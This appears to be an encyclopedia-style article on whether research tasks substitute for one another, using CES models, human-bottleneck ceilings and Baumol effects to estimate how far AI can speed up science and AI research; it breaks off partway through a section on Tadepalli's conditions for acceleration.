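# Perfect substitutability among research tasks in AI-driven scientific progress

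## What it means for one research task to substitute for another

In the economics of technological progress, perfect substitutability among research tasks is the assumption that more of any kind of research work can make up for less of any other kind, at a fixed rate and without limit. All the work that goes into a discovery can then be treated as one quantity, research effort. Standard growth models of the 1990s make this assumption, and several forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up research have adopted it from them. It matters more now because AI systems have improved much faster at some kinds of research work than at others. If the assumption holds, a laboratory with an enormous supply of AI-written code has, in effect, an enormous supply of research effort. Otherwise, the laboratory may advance only as fast as people can do the work that AI cannot yet do.

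In this literature, a research task is one of the distinct pieces of work that a result requires. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) gives two examples. An economics project that uses United States government records might involve thinking of a question and a way to answer it, getting approval from the Census Bureau, travelling to a secure data centre, learning how the databases work, writing the statistical code, checking the results and clearing them for release. Developing a cancer drug requires identifying a mutation that drives the disease, establishing the structure and function of the protein involved, finding a compound that disrupts the protein without serious side effects, and testing that compound in cells, animals and humans.

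Suppose that an AI system multiplies the amount of code the drug project can write by a thousand, but nobody has yet given the compound to an animal. The extra code could improve screening programs, which would save an experiment for each compound they discard that would have failed. But the project cannot find out how toxic this compound is in a living body by writing more code. Coding can therefore replace some experiments but not others, and the dispute over substitutability is about how much experimentation it can replace.

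### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how readily one task substitutes for another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose the time needed for coding falls by 1 per cent relative to the time needed for experiments. Researchers who want as much output as possible from their time will then raise the ratio of code to experiments by σ per cent. If σ is high, they shift readily towards the task that has become relatively quicker, whereas if σ is near zero, they keep roughly the same proportions however much the relative times change.

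Most models of research tasks combine them with a formula that holds σ constant (a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function):

R = ( Σ wᵢ rᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is research output, rᵢ is the output of task i, and wᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to one. The formula computes a kind of average, and σ determines which kind. Benjamin Jones, who writes θ for the exponent (σ−1)/σ, lists the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum as special cases.

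A case with two equally weighted tasks, coding and experiments, shows how much R depends on σ. Both tasks start with an output of 1, then coding rises to 1,000 while experiments stay at 1. With σ infinite, R is the arithmetic mean, about 500. At σ = 1 it is the geometric mean, about 32. At σ = 0.5 it is the harmonic mean, just under 2, and at σ = 0 it is the smaller of the two outputs, so R stays at 1. If experiments then stop altogether, R is still 500 under perfect substitution and 250 at σ = 2, but it is zero for every σ of one or less, so in this family of models the extra coding can make up for the missing experiments only if σ is above one.

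When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0, tasks are perfect complements and research requires them in fixed proportions, which economists call a Leontief function. When σ is 1, the function is Cobb–Douglas, and when σ is infinite, the tasks are perfect substitutes. More generally, tasks are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarce task limits total research output.

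When the elasticity of substitution σ equals 1, a task can be essential, meaning that nothing is produced without it, and still not cap what the other tasks can achieve. The model in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, has this property. They divide science into question generation, idea generation, solution design and testing, and write scientific productivity as the product of the productivities of these four stages. If testing produces nothing, science produces nothing. Yet a team that becomes ten times worse at testing and ten times better at generating ideas is as productive as before, and a thousandfold gain in one stage raises overall productivity a thousandfold. Agrawal and colleagues correctly say that a bottleneck in any stage lowers scientific productivity, but in their model gains in other stages can offset it. Showing that experiments are indispensable is therefore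 not enough to show that slow experiments put a ceiling on AI-driven science.

### From a faster task to a faster project

The averages above take the output of each task as given. In practice researchers respond to a faster tool by moving their time, and the total gain depends on where they move it. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, works this out for two tasks. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, starts from a person who divides a fixed amount of time so as to get the most output. At the best division, an extra hour adds the same amount to the total whichever task it goes to. That condition fixes the share of time each task receives. Putting those shares back into the CES function, and dividing the new output by the old, makes the unobservable weights drop out. For any number of tasks the result is

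total gain = ( Σ sᵢ gᵢ^(σ−1) )^(1/(σ−1))

where sᵢ is the share of effort that went into task i before the change and gᵢ is the factor by which its productivity rose. At σ = 1 the exponent would require a division by zero, and the formula's limit takes over: each gᵢ raised to the power sᵢ, all multiplied together.

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day on coding and four on experiments, and AI makes the coding 8 times faster. If the tasks are perfect complements, the researcher still needs coding and experiments in the same proportion. The coding now takes half an hour and the experiments still take four hours, so a day's work fits into 4.5 hours and output rises by a factor of 8/4.5, or about 1.78. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, the researcher drops the experiments and codes all day, and output rises by a factor of 8.

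| σ between the two tasks | Share of time on coding afterwards | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 11% | 1.78 times |
| 0.5 | 26% | 2.18 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 89% | 4.5 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 100% | 8 times |

The same tool thus yields gains that differ by a factor of 4.5. The middle column shows that researchers spend less time on the work AI has sped up if tasks are complements, because the slow work now holds them up, and more time on it if tasks are substitutes. As Cunningham points out, an observer who knows the time shares before and after can infer σ from them. A team that gave half its time to coding before an eightfold speed-up and a quarter of its time afterwards would have a σ of about 0.47.

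The elasticity of substitution, σ, makes little difference for small improvements. Cunningham calculates that a tool which makes half of someone's work 1.1 times faster raises output by 4.8 per cent at σ = 0 and by 5.0 per cent at σ = 2. This follows from Hulten's theorem (1978), which states that the effect of a small productivity gain is the size of the gain times the share of the work it affects, whatever the elasticity. But making a tenth of the work five times faster raises output by 8.7 per cent at σ = 0, by 17.5 per cent at σ = 1 and by 40 per cent at σ = 2. Perfect substitution was therefore a fairly harmless simplification while research tools improved slowly and more or less evenly, though even in the 1.1-times example it doubles the estimated gain, to 10 per cent. It is no longer harmless when a tool multiplies the speed of one kind of work and doesn't change the rest.

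The formula requires the shares of effort before the speed-up, and using later shares can reverse which value of σ gives the larger gain. If people spend a tenth of their time on the fivefold-faster work *after* adopting the tool, the implied gain is 40 per cent at σ = 0 and 8.7 per cent at σ = 2, whereas in the earlier pair the gain was larger at σ = 2. This is because, with perfect complements (σ = 0), work that takes a tenth of the time now must have taken more than a third of it before, while at σ = 2 people must have done very little of this work before the tool sped it up.

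METR (2026) illustrates the problem with a software engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time a pull request takes, and the engineer, who keeps the same hours for each activity, now writes eight. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises output on a stated kind of work. It is 33 per cent for the old day's work, which would take six hours with AI, and 50 per cent for the new day's work, which would have taken twelve hours without it. The value of the engineer's output rises by an amount between those figures, depending on how well pull requests substitute for documents. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, it rises by 41 per cent. In another METR example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, and the three figures become 67, 200 and 124 per cent.

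The gap can become much wider than that. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have done when they took so long but which people do often once AI makes them quick. One of the two began building personal apps when an AI coding agent could produce a working one at the first attempt. The agent did months of work in minutes. But he had written almost no personal software before, which is evidence that he did not value it highly, so the gain in value was modest. The same applies to research, where an AI system may produce literature reviews and extra charts that would have taken weeks by hand and that no one would have spent weeks on. This is also a weakness of the formula, because a constant σ assumes that people respond to a fall in the time required in the same way however long the task takes. For very large speed-ups, Cunningham would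 rather trace the whole demand curve, which shows how much of a task people choose to do depending on how long it takes.

All these calculations assume that people allocate their time well. METR concedes that people act on the speed-up they believe they are getting, which may differ from the real one, and that they sometimes use a tool in order to learn it. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a canonical way of dividing work into tasks. A chatbot may translate the paragraphs people choose to give it five times faster than they could, but "translation" also covers work they would never give it. Applying the fivefold gain to all translation then overstates the benefit.

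The value of σ also depends on the level at which it is measured. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI automation, models firms that cannot alter their proportions, but derives an economy-wide elasticity between zero and one because the mix of firms can change. Something similar is plausible in science. A drug trial needs a certain number of patients however much software is available, but the company running it can move money towards projects that need more computation and fewer trials. An estimate of σ for a single project is therefore probably too low for a whole field, and an estimate for a field is little help in judging whether code can replace a project's next experiment.

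### Three claims that share a name

Writers on AI and research use the word "substitution" for at least three claims:

(i) within a task, AI can replace a human;

(ii) between tasks, more of one kind of work can replace another kind;

(iii) across inputs, research labour can replace equipment and computing power.

Only claim (ii) is about σ as defined here. Evidence for claim (i) is by far the easiest to collect, since one can give the same programming problem to an engineer and a machine. Readers can easily mistake the result for evidence for the other two claims.

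That inference fails even when replacement within the task is perfect. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of automation in which the output of task i is

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

K stands for machines, L for human labour, and each ψ for the amount that one unit of machine or labour produces at that task. The two terms are added, so machines and people are perfect substitutes within the task. If a machine does the work of three people, three people can always replace it, and the task goes to whichever is cheaper per unit of output. The model then combines the tasks with σ below one. Suppose machines raise the output of every task but one to infinity. In Jones and Tonetti's equally weighted illustration, total output then equals the output of the remaining task, and it is lower still if the other outputs are very large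 but finite. Charles Jones calls such limiting tasks weak links. AI could match a laboratory's staff at nearly every task, and the laboratory could still produce results only at the pace of the remaining one.

Claim (iii) is about the things researchers work with. The main example in AI research is chips, which have two uses. Inference compute runs the AI systems that act as researchers, while experimental compute powers the trial training runs that human and AI researchers use to test ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat human labour, inference compute and experimental compute as separate inputs, any of which could become the bottleneck. A laboratory whose AI performs every intellectual task as well as its staff might still have to wait for chips. Careful thought can save some trial runs, but it is unclear how many. Published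 estimates of how the two relate range from strict complements to substitutes.

Not all equipment belongs under claim (iii). Benjamin Jones counts telescopes, microscopes and thermometers as machines that took over observation tasks from the human senses, which makes them early cases of claim (i). A device falls under claim (i) if it does something a researcher would otherwise do, and under claim (iii) if it supplies something the researcher needs in order to work at all.

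Economists have also estimated a fourth quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour in the whole economy, which modellers often use in place of σ because they have no closer estimate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, place it at or below one today, and use perfect substitution between machines and workers as the extreme case in which machines can drive growth on their own. This elasticity differs from σ because when machines become cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do, which adds to the measured substitution between capital and labour even if the tasks themselves are no less complementary. Jones and Tonetti conclude that the capital–labour figure is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks.

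### From research effort to technological progress

To get from research output to the pace of progress, economists use an idea production function. The usual form goes back to a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, R is research output, and δ is a constant. For AI, one can think of A as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training a model to a given standard takes less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 for models that match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

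The exponent λ, which lies between zero and one, accounts for duplicated work. Two teams working at the same time may find the same thing, so doubling research may not double progress. With λ at 0.5, doubling R speeds up progress by only 41 per cent.

The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ R^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises unless research grows to compensate. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate for a given amount of research. Tadepalli gives examples of gains that AI developers could make only once, such as removing duplicated text from the training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

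In this equation R is a single number, and a model has perfect substitutability if it calculates R by adding up researchers, weighted by productivity. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and this seems right, since a crowd of beginners may never ask the question an expert would begin with.

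The objection applies to how such models construct R, not to the idea production function itself. Tadepalli keeps the equation but builds R out of complementary tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can. Within each task, his version still lets quantity make up for quality, so a lot of mediocre work counts the same as a little excellent work. He acknowledges this, and calls the assumption more palatable for one task than for research as a whole. That seems right for writing a test suite, but much less obviously right for choosing what to study.

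AI research differs from most other research in that its product can do some of the work. Let X be the research labour that AI systems supply, measured in human-researcher equivalents. Better algorithms raise A, which gets more research out of the same chips, so X grows even if the laboratory buys no hardware and hires nobody. A higher X raises R, which in turn speeds up the improvement of A. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent rise in A, with human labour and computing power fixed, raises dA/dt by more than 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues stress that such a feedback loop can still fade, because ideas get harder to find as research advances. The loop is most likely to sustain itself under perfect substitutability, because research output is then the sum of human and AI labour. A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to 99,000 more would nearly double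 its research output by doubling its AI labour. If the tasks are complements and people must still do some of them, the same doubling adds less to R, which weakens the feedback.

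## How far research speeds up when only some tasks are automated

The benefit of extra AI labour to research depends on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. The automated share, α, is the fraction of research tasks that AI can perform, weighted by the human work they take. The rest are human-only tasks. Research capacity is the most research output that a laboratory can get from its L human researchers and AI labour X. If research effort were a single quantity, capacity would be L + X whatever the value of α. But when tasks are complementary and α is below one, extra AI labour cannot raise capacity above a ceiling.

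### The ceiling when AI labour is unlimited

A laboratory without AI does best by spreading its people evenly across tasks, because the tasks carry equal weight and extra work on any one of them is worth less the more work it already gets. We can choose units so that each task then has an output of L. Research output is an average of these equal task outputs, so it is also L, whichever kind of average is used.

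Now give the laboratory unlimited AI labour on a share α of the tasks. The CES formula raises each task's output to the power (σ−1)/σ before adding the results. This power is negative when σ is below one, which turns an enormous output into a number close to zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the sum. Only the human-only tasks remain. If each has an output of r, research output is

R = ( (1−α) r^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1)) = r (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ))

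The people who used to do the automated tasks are now free. If all of them move, L people cover a share 1−α of the tasks instead of the whole, and r rises from L to L/(1−α). Putting that into the equation gives the ceiling:

maximum research capacity = L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli, who calls this the human-bottleneck bound, proves that no assignment of people and AI systems can exceed it.

The ceiling is the product of two gains. The first is a factor of (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)), because the automated tasks no longer limit research. The second is a factor of 1/(1−α), because people move to the remaining tasks. If people cannot move, r stays at L and the laboratory gets only the first factor. At σ = 0 that factor is 1, so the laboratory gains nothing.

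Suppose that 100 researchers are split evenly across ten tasks, and that AI takes over nine of the tasks, supplying unlimited free labour for them. If σ is 0, research needs all ten tasks in fixed proportions. If all 100 people then work on the tenth task, they do ten times as much of it, and research output rises tenfold. But if the other 90 don't know how to do the tenth task, the original ten continue at their old pace, and automation saves 90 salaries without increasing research output.

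| Automated share (α) | People move, σ = 0 | People move, σ = 0.5 | People cannot move, σ = 0 | People cannot move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2L | 4L | L | 2L |
| 90% | 10L | 100L | L | 10L |
| 99% | 100L | 10,000L | L | 100L |

If researchers can move to the tasks that are not yet automated, raising the automated share from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the maximum speed-up by as much as raising it from zero to 90 per cent. A laboratory that has automated most of its work can therefore still have most of the possible speed-up ahead of it.

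The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ, which, according to Tadepalli, nobody has estimated for AI research. He uses 0.61 and considers values from 0 to 0.83, mostly taken from models of economic growth. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 2L when σ is 0 and about 59L when σ is 0.83. With 90 per cent automated, it runs from 10L to roughly 760,000L over the same range. The highest ceiling would not matter in practice, because a laboratory would run out of chips for its AI researchers long before reaching it.

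### What a limited supply of AI labour can do

When AI labour is limited, the laboratory has to spread X over the automated tasks, so each of them gets X/α, while each human-only task gets L/(1−α). Tadepalli puts these amounts into the CES formula and finds that research capacity is

R* = [ α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is no greater than X/(L+X). For a larger automated share, R* is simply L + X.

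At σ = 0.5, the long expression reduces to 1/R* = α²/X + (1−α)²/L. Suppose a laboratory has AI labour equivalent to nine researchers for each human researcher, and AI performs half the tasks. With L set to 1, X is 9 and α is 0.5, so 1/R* is 0.25/9 + 0.25, or about 0.278, and capacity is 3.6 times L. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Automated share (α), σ = 0.5 | 9 AI researcher-equivalents per human | 99 per human | Unlimited |
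|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6L | 3.96L | 4L |
| 90% | 10L | 55L | 100L |
| 99% | 10L | 100L | 10,000L |
| Simple addition, any share | 10L | 100L | Unlimited |

With half the tasks automated, nine AI researchers per human bring the laboratory's capacity to within a tenth of its ceiling, and raising the ratio to 99 adds only another 10 per cent. With 90 per cent automated, the same increase in AI labour multiplies capacity by 5.5. Simple addition overstates the half-automated laboratory's capacity by a factor of nearly three with nine AI researchers per human and by a factor of 25 with 99. At σ = 0, the laboratory with 99 AI researchers per human and 90 per cent of tasks automated has a capacity of 10L, whereas simple addition gives 100L.

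The formula also gives the value of a human researcher when AI labour is plentiful. In the 55L case, adding one human raises capacity by about 30 researchers' worth, while adding one AI researcher-equivalent raises it by a quarter of a researcher's worth. One human is therefore worth 121 AI researchers to the laboratory, even though the two are equally productive at any task both can do. The difference arises only because humans can do some tasks that AI cannot.

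### When people and AI systems add up after all

Two cases in the tables are a good defence of simply adding human and AI researchers together. At 90 per cent automation with nine AI researchers per human, capacity is exactly the sum, 10L, even though the tasks are complements. Capacity also equals the sum at 99 per cent automation with 99 AI researchers per human.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally weighted tasks, 100 people, and AI labour worth 900 more researchers. Ideally, it would divide these 1,000 workers evenly, with ten on each task. If AI can do 95 of the tasks, the other five need 50 people, and the remaining 50 people can work alongside the AI systems, so every task has its ten workers. If AI can do 90, the ten human-only tasks need all 100 people. If AI can do only 80, the 20 human-only tasks need 200 people, but the laboratory has only 100, so those tasks limit the laboratory's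 overall progress.

In general, an even division requires (1−α)(L+X) people on human-only tasks. The laboratory has L people, so it can divide its workers evenly if α is at least X/(L+X). Every task then has an output of L + X, and so does research as a whole. This threshold doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution, because averaging equal outputs gives the same result however strongly the tasks complement each other.

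Economists knew this result before anyone applied it to AI research. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) derives it for a whole economy, with capital in place of AI labour. In its example, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the two become interchangeable at the margin once machines can perform 10/11 of all tasks. This holds for any σ above zero. The paper also shows that automating more tasks beyond this threshold adds nothing to output if the amounts of capital and labour stay the same. A laboratory with nine AI researchers per human would therefore get as much research from 90 per cent automation as from complete automation. On this view, critics are wrong to insist that AI must perform every task before human and AI labour can be added together.

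However, the threshold rises with the supply of AI labour. It is 90 per cent with nine AI researchers per human, 99 per cent with 99, and 99.9 per cent with 999. If a laboratory keeps adding chips or making its AI systems cheaper to run without raising α, the threshold will eventually exceed α. Simple addition therefore becomes less reliable as AI labour grows relative to the range of tasks it covers, and is least reliable in forecasts that combine vast numbers of AI researchers with a fixed list of tasks they cannot do.

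How much the sum L + X overstates research capacity just below the threshold depends on σ. With 99 AI researchers per human, the sum is 100L. If σ is 0.5, actual capacity is 99L at 98 per cent automation and 86L at 95 per cent. If σ is 0, it is 50L and 20L. A forecaster who thinks tasks are only mildly complementary could reasonably use L + X to approximate the capacity of a laboratory close to the threshold.

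### Coverage, mobility and quality

Using the threshold requires knowing what share of research tasks AI performs. Tadepalli notes that there is no comprehensive list of AI research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI performs. Benjamin Jones suggests starting with PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system at the time could replicate 21 per cent of the work. If that were the automated share, human and AI research effort would simply add together only while AI supplied less than about 0.27 researcher-equivalents per human. The 21 per cent figure is out of date, and newer systems would presumably do better. Replication also covers only part of research, because somebody else has already chosen the question and found that the method works.

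A test score can exaggerate coverage. In the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a recorded talk, Benjamin Jones points out that an AI system with 98 per cent has done very well on an exam, where the marks are added up, but in a research project the other 2 per cent can ruin the result. If nobody knows in advance which 2 per cent is wrong, someone has to check all of it, and that checking is another research task. In his paper, Jones expects laboratories to add verification tasks wherever mistakes would be serious, and says that AI may have to verify its own work reliably before it can take over many more tasks. He also cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comment that new tools can create new work for people. Automating a task may therefore raise α by less than the task's share of working hours.

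The threshold result also depends on people being able to move to the tasks AI leaves undone. A study of papers and patents presented in the San Francisco Fed talk found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had, and that this penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s. Jones attributes this to what he calls the burden of knowledge, because each person can master only a shrinking share of what is known. These were moves between subjects, though, and a programmer who starts designing experiments in the same field may find the change easier. But even within one subject, a person may be unable to take on a task that requires years of laboratory practice.

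Imperfect mobility between tasks reduces the gain from reassigning researchers but does not eliminate it. Suppose that, in the earlier laboratory of 100 people and ten tasks, the 90 who move to the tenth task are half as productive there as its ten specialists. The laboratory then has the equivalent of 55 specialists on that task, so with unlimited AI labour its output rises by a factor of 5.5 at σ = 0, compared with 10 if everyone were equally productive. At σ = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 55 instead of 100.

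If human researchers cannot switch tasks, adding the numbers of human and AI researchers overstates research capacity, even in a laboratory at the threshold where the sum would otherwise hold. Suppose a laboratory has L human researchers, nine AI researchers per human, and 90 per cent of its tasks automated. The AI systems join the people already working on the automated tasks, while effort on the human-only tasks stays the same. Capacity is then 5.5L if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and only L if σ is 0, compared with 10L from simple addition. Anyone applying the sum to a particular laboratory would have to show that its programmers can do the work its AI systems cannot. Over a longer period, the laboratory could hire new staff instead of retraining existing ones, if people with the scarce skills exist.

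Simple addition also assumes that quantity can make up for quality within each task. A thousand of Tadepalli's first-year students could probably label data, or run a long list of well-specified tests, at least as fast as Alec Radford. But if the task is to decide which of two unproven ideas should get the lab's chips for the next three months, the students will disagree, and someone will still have to know whose opinion to follow.

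The difference depends largely on whether someone can easily recognise good work. Suppose a weak AI system solves a problem correctly in 1 per cent of its attempts and a perfect checker accepts only correct answers. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99 per cent, so quantity can make up for quality, although the system has to run 500 times. A formal proof is close to this case because a computer can check every step.

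Most checkers let some mistakes through. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies AI systems that write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of tests. Suppose a system writes a correct program in 20 per cent of attempts and, in another 10 per cent, a faulty program that the tests fail to catch. Two-thirds of the programs that pass are then correct, however many attempts the system makes, so more attempts cannot bring it up to the level of a stronger system that is right 80 per cent of the time on its first attempt. On two standard sets of programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that less accurate models also produced more of these undetected errors. When they counted the harm done by wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

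The AI models in that study are old, and better tests would raise the limit. But the mechanism does not depend on the AI model, and it is likely to matter more for research than for programming exercises, because many research tasks have no test that researchers can run immediately. A laboratory may learn only years later whether it chose the right problem. If extra attempts cannot bring an AI system up to the necessary standard at a task, that task counts as human-only in the capacity calculation, even if the system can produce a plausible-looking answer. Reclassifying such tasks can greatly reduce capacity. In the laboratory with 99 AI researchers per human and σ at 0.5, reclassifying 9 per cent of all tasks lowers α from 99 to 90 per cent and capacity from 100L to 55L.

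Adding AI researchers to human ones (L + X) is reasonable once an AI system can do a researcher's whole job. As Tadepalli notes, earlier models of accelerating AI progress start from AI research that is already fully automated. Modellers can then calculate the number of AI researchers by dividing the available computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, by the amount that one AI researcher needs. Without a system that can do the whole job, that amount is undefined. The formula therefore doesn't justify counting each of today's coding agents as an additional researcher.

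### The same ceiling in a research budget

A laboratory can also respond to AI by changing what it buys. In Benjamin Jones's paper, a laboratory divides a fixed research budget between people and machines, at given prices, to make progress as fast as possible. His "machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, and the laboratory uses a machine for a task only when it does more per dollar than a person. Jones argues that anyone who makes a claim about AI's effect on a field must take a position on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, which is σ in another notation.

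Let s be the share of the budget spent on machines. If the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)). This is the human-bottleneck bound with a share of spending in place of a share of tasks. In official statistics, labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets s at one-third. With σ at 0.5, the factor is 2.25. Better machines multiply the speed of progress by 1.5, and spending the money they save on more researchers multiplies it by 1.5 again. A laboratory that could not hire more researchers would get only the first of these gains.

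| Change in what machines can do (σ = 0.5, s = 1/3) | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at every task machines now perform | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive at half of those tasks, with no change in the other half | 1.44 times |
| Take over all human tasks, but no more productive than existing machines (which do half of all tasks) | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive, and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
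| Infinitely productive, and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The 1.44 in the table is for an AI that replaces computers and software but has no effect on telescopes, buildings and electricity. The most surprising row is the one on complete automation, where machines that can do everything but have only a moderate cost advantage over people only slightly more than double the pace of research, because the budget must still cover their cost. In the human-staff model, the corresponding limit is L + X, which is low when X is low.

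Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. At σ = 0.5 this is impossible until machines take over about half of the tasks that people now perform, however good the machines are. If people keep 40 per cent of their present tasks, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to become about 100 times more productive. If people keep 20 per cent, about ten times is enough. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagined in 2024. If more than half of human research tasks require something that a data centre cannot do, on these assumptions even an unlimited number of geniuses would not bring a tenfold speed-up.

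That conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate of σ. Jones bases his estimate mainly on a study of scientific papers and patents that he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of fields, and found σ below one in all of them and around 0.5 in the typical field. But the study measures how far a stronger team member can make up for a weaker one, which is only indirect evidence of how far more code can make up for fewer experiments. This is why Jones can cite an estimate while Tadepalli says that none exists.

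Jones also offers two tests that need no statistics. One is whether failure at a single task ruins the whole project. This cannot establish a ceiling, because tasks can be essential even when σ is exactly one. The other, more useful test is whether progress sped up greatly when an important task became vastly easier. A computer can now do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. Jones takes this as a sign of a low σ.

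Jones thinks that very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might do much less for drug development or particle physics. People need food, housing and health care as well as better software, so if AI speeds up research in only some of these areas, the slow ones limit the total gain to the economy. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. A speed-up far short of tenfold could still change a great deal. He calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year would make living standards about 50 times higher after 150 years.

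## Whether the feedback loop survives incomplete automation

The calculations so far take the supply of AI labour as given, but in AI research a laboratory's own results increase that supply. How much this increase speeds up the next round of research depends on the tasks that only humans can still do.

Let ω be the percentage by which research capacity rises when AI labour rises by 1 per cent. With nine AI researcher-equivalents per human, AI supplies nine-tenths of capacity under simple addition, so ω is 0.9. Suppose instead that AI performs only half the tasks and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Capacity then follows from 1/R* = α²/X + (1−α)²/L, and ω is the first term's share of the sum. The two terms are 0.028 and 0.25, so ω is about 0.1, compared with 0.9 under simple addition.

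| Gain in capacity from 1% more AI labour (σ = 0.5) | 9 AI researcher-equivalents per human | 99 per human |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks automated | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 90% automated | 0.90% | 0.45% |
| 99% automated | 0.90% | 0.99% |
| Simple addition | 0.90% | 0.99% |

Let η be the percentage by which AI labour rises when technology, A, rises by 1 per cent. Research capacity then rises by ωη per cent. In the idea production function, duplicated work reduces this to λωη per cent, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β percentage points. The growth rate of technology rises only if λωη is greater than β.

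If λη is twice β, for example, a laboratory with nine AI researchers per human gets 1.8 times the feedback it needs under simple addition. With half the tasks automated, it gets a fifth of what it needs, and progress slows. The slowdown worsens as the algorithms improve, because extra AI labour lowers ω. In the top row of the table, ω falls from 0.1 to 0.01 when AI labour grows elevenfold.

### The Baumol effect

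In whole economies, this pattern is known as the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often make up a shrinking share of GDP, while sectors with slow productivity growth make up a growing share. The slow sectors therefore have an increasing influence on the economy's overall growth rate.

The same thing happens to the researcher in the earlier example if she needs coding and experiments in fixed proportions and her coding speed doubles every year. She starts out spending four hours a day on each, and the work that filled those eight hours takes six after one year, five after two and four and a half after three. Her output rises by 33 per cent in the first year, 20 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third, although her coding tools improve at the same rate throughout.

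In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019; working paper 2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's point to AI. They treat AI as a continuation of earlier automation, in which machines take over one task after another, and suggest that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In this kind of task model, the future of research depends on whether automation stops partway, continues without ever finishing, or eventually covers every task.

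If automation stops at some share α of research tasks, cheaper AI labour cannot raise the limit that human-only tasks put on research capacity. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so technological growth eventually slows unless the laboratory keeps hiring people.

If automation continues, the ceiling rises. For example, if the human-only share halves every two years and σ is 0.5, the ceiling quadruples every two years. Technology can then grow exponentially without new human researchers, if there is enough AI labour to make use of the higher ceiling. But a steady pace of automation produces only a steady growth rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, the human-only share has to shrink at an ever faster rate.

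If automation is complete, the contributions of human and AI researchers add together and the Baumol effect no longer limits research, but acceleration is still not guaranteed. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on their own research, describes Aghion, Jones and Jones's model of a self-improving machine whose rate of improvement depends on its current capability. If each improvement is harder than the last, growth decays towards zero, and if returns are increasing, capability becomes infinite in finite time. In the notation used here, fully automated research accelerates if λη is greater than β and otherwise slows down, even without a human bottleneck.

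### Tadepalli's two conditions

Full automation isn't necessary for acceleration either, according to Tadepalli. In his model there are always some human-only tasks, but their share keeps shrinking as AI improves:

1 − α = A^(−μ) and X = cA^η Z

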